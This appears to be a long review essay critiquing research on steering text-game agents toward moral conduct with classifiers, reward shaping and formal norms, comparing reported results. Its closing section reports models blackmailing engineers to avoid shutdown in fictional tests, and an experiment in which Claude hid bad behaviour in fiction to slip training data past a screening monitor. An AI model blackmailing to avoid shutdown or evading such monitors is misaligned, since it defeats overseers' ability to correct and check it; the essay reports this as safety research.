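The baseline got the highest task score in the post office and learned not to do favours, because doing them made it lose forms. GG-pos and GG-mix also did almost no favours. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the normative reward was too small to make up for the lost forms, though the printed equations give no normative reward for a favour.

GG-shaped was the only agent that kept helping. The researchers describe it as 2 to 6 times more normative than the others throughout training, with a task score about 40% of the best observed. They see this as the agent giving up reward to be helpful, and it is their main argument for shaping the policy. Because the other agents showed almost no normative behavior, even six times as much may still be a small share.

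The classifier's scores are also consistent with a less favorable explanation, that GG-shaped may simply have become reluctant to walk. "Aid" has a difference of +0.110 and "stamp" has +0.090, so the preference for helping over stamping is slight. The large gap is between walking, which scores below zero in every direction, and everything else a clerk can do. An agent reluctant to walk would find fewer of the scattered forms, which would lower its task score, and would spend more of its 50 commands on whatever was within reach, including customers. Because moving counts as a task action, less walking would by itself raise the normative share.

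Whether that happened depends on details of the code, such as the sign of the actor's logits. If it did, it would produce both main results, the low score and the high normative share, without the agent taking customers into account. A count of steps walked would largely settle the question.

According to a caption in the preprint, an increase in normative actions did not cause the drop in task reward later in training, which is further evidence against a tradeoff between reward and normative behavior. The drop is also hard to interpret because the graph shows each agent's reward relative to the best score observed at the same episode. A falling line could mean that the agent got worse or that another agent got better.

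### Normative according to whom?

The abstract describes the trained policies as "perceived as being more normative", but the preprint contains no human ratings of the agents' conduct. The researchers themselves labelled the actions and used a program to count them.

A later project shows why that matters. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) count the 2021 paper among the two closest to their own, *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*. They worked with Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventures with moral labels written into the source code. To check the labels before relying on them, they picked 210 labelled moments at random, showed trained crowd workers each one with the 15 turns before it, and collected five judgements per moment.

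The workers considered 81% of the moments morally significant. They agreed with the label on whether the act was good or bad 67% of the time. Agreement fell to 50% when the label also had to match on who was affected, and to 24% when it had to match on severity too. Pairs of workers gave the same good-or-bad verdict 83% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.30. Ammanabrolu and colleagues responded by using only the good-or-bad part of the labels.

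Labels that experts wrote using an explicit rubric matched ordinary readers' judgments about two-thirds of the time. There is no particular reason to expect the 2021 labels to do better. Checking them would have taken little extra work, because the researchers had already hired crowd workers to write the descriptions.

The comparison also favored the three GG agents. They were compared only with each other and with a baseline that had no way to take norms into account. This was the usual practice. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed several dozen papers published up to the start of 2024 and found that most compared their method with a baseline that made no attempt at ethics. Very few research teams shared a test setting, so there was little else to compare with.

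The same review lists 22 papers that change an agent's reward and 8 that change its policy, with only three on both lists. Al Nahian and colleagues usefully tried both, with one classifier and in the same games. Changing the reward worked better in Superhero World, while changing the policy had more effect in Clerk World. Their discussion is more favourable to GG-shaped, saying it performs at least as many normative actions as the other two agents as long as the descriptions don't mislead the classifier. Since all three agents worked from the same descriptions, I'd call that condition an excuse rather than a result.

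The researchers say the classifier is sensitive to phrasing because they used crowd workers' wording to avoid bias. They add that this sensitivity is a reminder that norms are subjective, and that people can describe an acceptable act so that it sounds unacceptable. This is a fair defence of the procedure, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the scores, because an agent that avoids walking south isn't facing a subjective question about norms.

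The researchers also reply that another classifier could replace the GG model, although suitable training texts are uncommon. The phrasing experiment partly supports this, since better scores led to better conduct. But a better classifier wouldn't fix a rule that multiplies by a zero reward or reverses its effect when a logit is negative. The researchers also warn against using models trained in such text worlds in real settings.

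Even a perfect count of good actions would not show whether the agent was responding to the right features of a situation, which Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish from doing the right thing. In their terms, someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying gets things right, while someone who gives the same amount because most doctors have brown eyes does not. If a superhero spares the robber under one set of sentences and shoots under another, it is responding to the sentences.

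Harrison, one of the 2021 researchers, has since worked on getting more than a single verdict from the comic strip. In the slides for *Practical Value Alignment Using GPT-4o (and T5)* (University of Kentucky, 2024), a language model receives a description of the scene, the action, and whether the action complies with a norm. It then has to connect that verdict to the scene by naming at least two values that the action represents, from a list that includes being curious and being capable, and explaining each choice.

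## Larger tests of classifier-guided agents, 2021 to 2026

Al Nahian and colleagues built their own games and decided which moves were normative. Later in 2021, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues tried the same general idea in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, using games that had not been designed for the purpose. They chose 25 text adventures, including three *Zork* games, from Infocom, a leading game company of the 1980s. The games have 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 interactive objects. Hendrycks and colleagues count only 12 locations and no usable objects in the worlds of Al Nahian and colleagues. The object count looks wrong, since the clerk in Clerk World picks up forms and stamps them.

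### Jiminy Cricket

Infocom's source code had recently resurfaced. A team of students learned the language it was written in and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines, labelling every place where the player does something morally significant. Each label records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale of 1 to 3. Murder gets a 3, theft a 2 and attempted theft a 1. An agent's immorality score is the total severity of its bad acts toward others in one attempt at a game.

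The labels are used only for scoring, so the agents have to get their norms from another source. The games' rewards don't help, because 17.2% of the rewarded actions in expert players' walkthroughs are immoral by these labels.

Hendrycks and colleagues started from an existing agent called CALM. In CALM, the language model GPT-2 suggests commands that a player might plausibly type next, and a second network estimates the future reward from each (its Q-value). The researchers added a classifier, a version of the language model RoBERTa that had learned from short everyday scenarios with moral verdicts. If its immorality score f(a) for a command passes a threshold τ, the agent subtracts 10 from the command's value:

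Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10 × 1[f(a) > τ]

The bracket equals 1 when the score is above τ and 0 otherwise. A penalty of 10 is large enough to ban the command in practice. The classifier's input is only the word "I" followed by the command, with no information about the situation.

The table shows averages over all 25 games, with five starting points in each. The "perfect" classifier uses the students' labels instead of RoBERTa's scores.

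| Agent | Immorality | Completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CALM without norms | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Subtract 10 above the threshold | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Subtract 10 × the raw score, no threshold | 2.42 | 3.08 |
| Reward shaping (−0.5 per immoral act) | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| Reward shaping, perfect classifier | 1.26 | 3.64 |
| Subtract 10, perfect classifier | 0.13 | 3.52 |
| Random choice | 2.75 | 0.88 |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100 |

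The threshold rule cut immorality by 39% and hardly changed completion. The paper's text gives the cut as 64%, which doesn't match its table. About half of the drop comes from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*. Across the other 23 games, immorality fell by about a quarter.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the agent behaved better without sacrificing performance, but all the trained agents performed poorly, getting through less than 4% of the games on average. Finishing the games by the expert route gives an immorality score of 14.12, more than four times CALM's. An agent good enough to reach the scenes that reward theft or killing would probably lose points under this rule.

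The other rows are relevant to the design of the 2021 GG agents. GG-shaped used its classifier's raw scores, so every small error in them affected its choices. Raw scores did worse in Jiminy Cricket too, on both immorality and completion. Subtracting also avoids GG-shaped's problem with negative numbers, because it lowers a command's value whether that value is positive or negative.

A threshold wouldn't have fixed the GG model, though, because on its average scores, any cutoff strict enough to ban shooting the robbers would also have banned asking them to surrender and walking in any direction. The quality of the classifier matters more than the rule. RoBERTa scored only 63.4% on a hard set of moral questions, and replacing it with the correct labels reduced immorality from 1.90 to 0.13.

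Policy shaping beat reward shaping with either classifier, but the comparison isn't quite fair, since one penalty was 10 and the other 0.5. The reward-shaped agent also had to commit an immoral act before it could learn from the penalty, whereas policy shaping's penalty applied from the first step of training. Hendrycks and colleagues point out one advantage of reward shaping, which is that the penalty comes after the act and so can take the consequences into account. Neither penalty gives an agent any reason to help someone, which was the point of Clerk World.

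### Removing harmful options in advance

Ammanabrolu and colleagues, who had crowd workers check the Jiminy Cricket labels, also built an agent for these games, called GALAD. Its norms come from Delphi, an 11-billion-parameter language model trained on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements. Delphi can rate an act as neutral, which the GG model could not, and it takes the scene as input along with the command.

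Running Delphi at every step would have taken too much computing time, so the researchers used it once, before training the agent. They trained a small language model on transcripts of other text games to suggest commands, weighting each example by 1 − P(bad), where P(bad) is Delphi's probability that the command is wrong in that scene. The model therefore learned less from harmful commands and suggested fewer of them, and GALAD can choose only from its suggestions.

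GALAD did 25% less harm than the threshold rule for each percentage point of the game it completed. The difference in total harm was smaller: 1.26 for GALAD and 1.48 for the threshold rule, on a scale that ignores severity. GALAD completed 3.76% of the game, and the threshold rule completed 3.39%. Adding policy shaping or reward shaping to GALAD raised total harm to 1.33 and 1.53, respectively. Ammanabrolu and colleagues take this as a reason to teach an agent what not to do before it starts on the task. But they ran both additions with a smaller version of Delphi, so a weaker classifier may partly explain the increase.

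### Shaping a trained agent only when it acts

All of these agents need retraining if the norms change. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead adjust a trained agent's choices during play, without retraining it. They tested this on ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark of 134 text games in which the player picks from a list of options. The benchmark labels options that involve conduct such as deception, killing or seeking power.

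The base agent learns from the game's reward only. A separate classifier for each kind of conduct, trained on other MACHIAVELLI games, gives every option a logit for how likely it is to involve, say, deception. Reversing the sign of the logits and applying softmax gives the least deceptive options the highest probabilities. The final policy is a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities:

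π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_classifier(a)

With α at 0 the agent plays as it learned to, and with α at 1 its choices depend only on the classifier. A good rating always helps an option here, unlike in GG-shaped, but averaging means a bad rating can't rule an option out. Suppose the agent can either attack a guard or walk away. It would attack with probability 90%, and the classifier gives the attack 2%. With α at 0.5, the agent still attacks 46% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them, as Griffith and colleagues did in 2013, would reduce that to about 16%.

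Drawing an option from this average is equivalent to tossing a weighted coin at every scene to decide whether the classifier or the agent chooses. At equal weighting, the classifier, which ignores the score, makes half the moves. Where no option is deceptive, those moves are close to random.

The results look much as expected from that. Points are a percentage of those available, and violations are scaled so that random play scores 100.

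| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 29.67 | 162 | 142 |
| Classifier weight 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 92 |
| Equal weighting (0.5) | 15.6 | 100 | 79 |
| Classifier only | 11.9 | 95 | 65 |
| Agent shaped in training | 27.65 | 106 | 98 |
| Random play | 11.98 | 100 | 100 |
| Perfect labels | 13.1 | 82 | 34 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their test-time method "outperforms" agents shaped during training in ethical behaviour, though earlier in the paper they call the two comparable. As evidence they cite a 62-point fall in violations at equal weighting, but random play achieves the same fall. At that weighting, the test-time agent has about 6 fewer violations than the agent shaped in training, but it earns 15.6 points rather than 27.65. At a weight of 0.2, the two agents have level violations, and the test-time agent still earns 31% fewer points.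 On these totals, the older method of shaping during training is clearly better for anyone who wants the game played well.

They also claim better results than language-model agents. Those agents ran on LLaMA 2 7B, a small model from 2023. When prompted to behave well, the LLaMA agent committed 97 violations, fewer than the equally weighted agent.

The totals understate how well the method works on the conduct it targets, because each test-time agent steered away from a single kind of conduct and the "all violations" column averages over these agents. On the targeted conduct, the method does much better than random play. The classifier-only agent that avoids killing scores 50 for killing, against 102 for the agent shaped in training. Someone who cares far more about one kind of harm than about the score gets a control that the older method doesn't offer, and can adjust it without retraining.

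The classifiers are a weak point. They catch about 90% of true cases but raise many false alarms, because the conduct they look for is rare. The reported scores imply that only about one in nine options flagged for killing involves it. Mujtaba and colleagues consider false alarms the safer kind of error, but these errors may well reduce the agent's points by steering it away from harmless options.

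When the researchers set the same control to increase deception, the score of the agent shaped in training rose from 98 to 162, above the plain agent's 142. Frazier and colleagues had worried in 2019 that somebody could swap their classifier's labels, and in this test reversing the control's sign was enough to undo the earlier training.

### Five values instead of one

Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing correlated negatively with deception and spying, probably because the games often offer a lie as the milder alternative to violence. A single moral score hides such trade-offs. In *Patronus*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, Sagar (2026) criticizes Jiminy Cricket and GALAD on this point, because they mark a command as bad without showing whether the problem is harm, betrayal or something else.

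Sagar's alternative uses moral foundations theory, a framework from psychology that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, each with an opposite vice. The agent's Q-values change according to

Q′ = Q − 10 × Σ wᵢ (viceᵢ − virtueᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight on foundation i, and each vice or virtue is 1 if present and 0 if not. Unlike the Jiminy Cricket rule, this one can favour a good act. With equal weights of 0.2, a single vice costs 2 instead of 10, so the rule is also closer to a fine than a ban. Sagar took other sets of weights from the average survey answers of American liberals, moderates and conservatives.

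In five Jiminy Cricket games, the equally weighted agent completed 6.29%, close to CALM's 6.55%, and committed about a third as many vices per percentage point completed (0.03 against 0.09). Sagar traced nearly all of its much higher measured virtue to one game, *Enchanter*, which sometimes stops the player from walking into danger. The language model that labelled the scenes had counted the game's warnings as acts of care by the player. Without *Enchanter*, measured virtue fell to almost zero for every agent.

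Vice still falls when *Enchanter* is excluded, but Patronus chose its actions using the same labels that were used to score them. This makes it a version of the perfect-classifier agent, and Sagar compares it with agents that had no access to the labels. Sagar also checked 150 of the labels and found 19% completely wrong. Loyalty and its opposite, betrayal, account for only 18 of the 767 labels, so the weight on loyalty rarely applied. The agent with liberal weights did the least harm and the one with conservative weights the most (0.79 and 0.88), as expected from their weights on care, but the amount of cheating didn't match the weights. Sagar attributes this mismatch to chance in what the agents explored, which could equally explain the small gap in harm.

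Splitting the score into five parts lets people see and adjust what the agent is avoiding. But it requires reliable labels for five things instead of one, and about two thirds of the labels in these games concern only one of them, care and its opposite, harm.

### Norms written as formulas

A different objection is that a classifier's norms are never written out. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) groups the journal version of the GG work with methods that rely on implicit or observed norms. Such methods have no explicit way to express that one duty outranks another, or that a permission makes an exception to a ban.

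*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025), an earlier paper from the same university, TU Wien, expresses each norm as an explicit formula in temporal logic. The formula defines a violation, such as "left home and didn't reach the market before sunset". Software turns it into a small state machine that follows events in the game. When the machine reaches its final state, the agent has broken the norm and loses a fixed number of points. The machine's state becomes part of the agent's state, as the position in the story tree did in Quixote, so a norm can depend on what happened earlier. The GG model couldn't take earlier events into account because it judged one sentence at a time.

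The researchers rank the norms, and an algorithm works out the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking. They prove that an optimal policy under these penalties breaks the top norm as little as possible, then the second norm as little as the first allows, and so on, with the agent's task last. (The count is an expected one that gives later violations less weight.)

In their example, a merchant must above all reach the market before sunset and should also avoid dangerous areas, but the only route passes through one. The trained merchant crosses that area and avoids a second one, even though the second leads to more goods. With only the rule about danger, the merchant circles near home until time runs out. Computing the penalties for these two norms in a small grid took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

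The algorithm is therefore impractical for larger games, so the 2026 paper searches for good penalties by trial and error. It tests this approach in Pac-Man, where eating a frightened ghost earns 200 points. An agent without norms ate about 3.7 ghosts per game and scored 1,490. An agent under a "vegan" norm against eating ghosts broke it less than once in a hundred games and scored 869. The difference is roughly what the ghosts were worth, so the norm had little other effect on the score. When the researchers added a permission to eat blue ghosts, the score rose to 1,214. They also paired the vegan norm with a conflicting, higher-ranked duty to eat a ghost early in the game. The better of two learning methods missed the deadline in under 4% of games and ate about one ghost per game, close to the minimum the duty requires. The other method won only 18% of its games.

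With the search, the penalties are no longer guaranteed to enforce the ranking. The researchers argue that a strict ranking can be a bad idea in an uncertain world, since a self-driving car that ranks avoiding collisions above everything else would never leave the garage.

Formal norms also require somebody to think of every rule and write it down, which is the problem that led Al Nahian and colleagues to use stories. The software must then recognise each relevant fact. It is easy to establish whether Pac-Man has eaten a ghost, but it would be much harder to write a formula that defines annoying a teammate.

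### Stories and language models

The researchers who began with stories also planned to study norms that depend on a sequence of events. *Learning Social Norms from Stories* (Frazier, 2022), a PhD proposal at Georgia Tech, reports initial work on judging conduct across several events but leaves behaviour over time for the final part of the thesis. The proposal also plans a large dataset of books and of film and television scripts, and describes large language models as uniquely suited to further training on stories.

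Researchers have since used fiction to test such models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that put models from across the industry into fictional ethical dilemmas. In these scenarios, some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

Fiction in training data can conceal material that teaches a model bad behaviour. In an experiment at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, had a Claude model produce data meant to teach a small experimental model bad behaviour and to get past a monitor similar to those the company uses to screen real training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers never deployed the resulting models, and the monitor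 is only one of several defences.

Claude was searching for the worst case, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary novels corrupt a model. It is still relevant to the old argument about villains. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno thought somebody would have to filter the stories, but some that teach bad conduct can get through even then.

A fictional setting can also make training text less harmful. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two ways of presenting the same false fact, though it does not study stories of good or bad conduct. Models became less misaligned when the training text described a world in which the false fact was true. The researchers saw no difference in harmful content between the two sets of text, so a classifier that looks for such content would have little basis for telling them apart.
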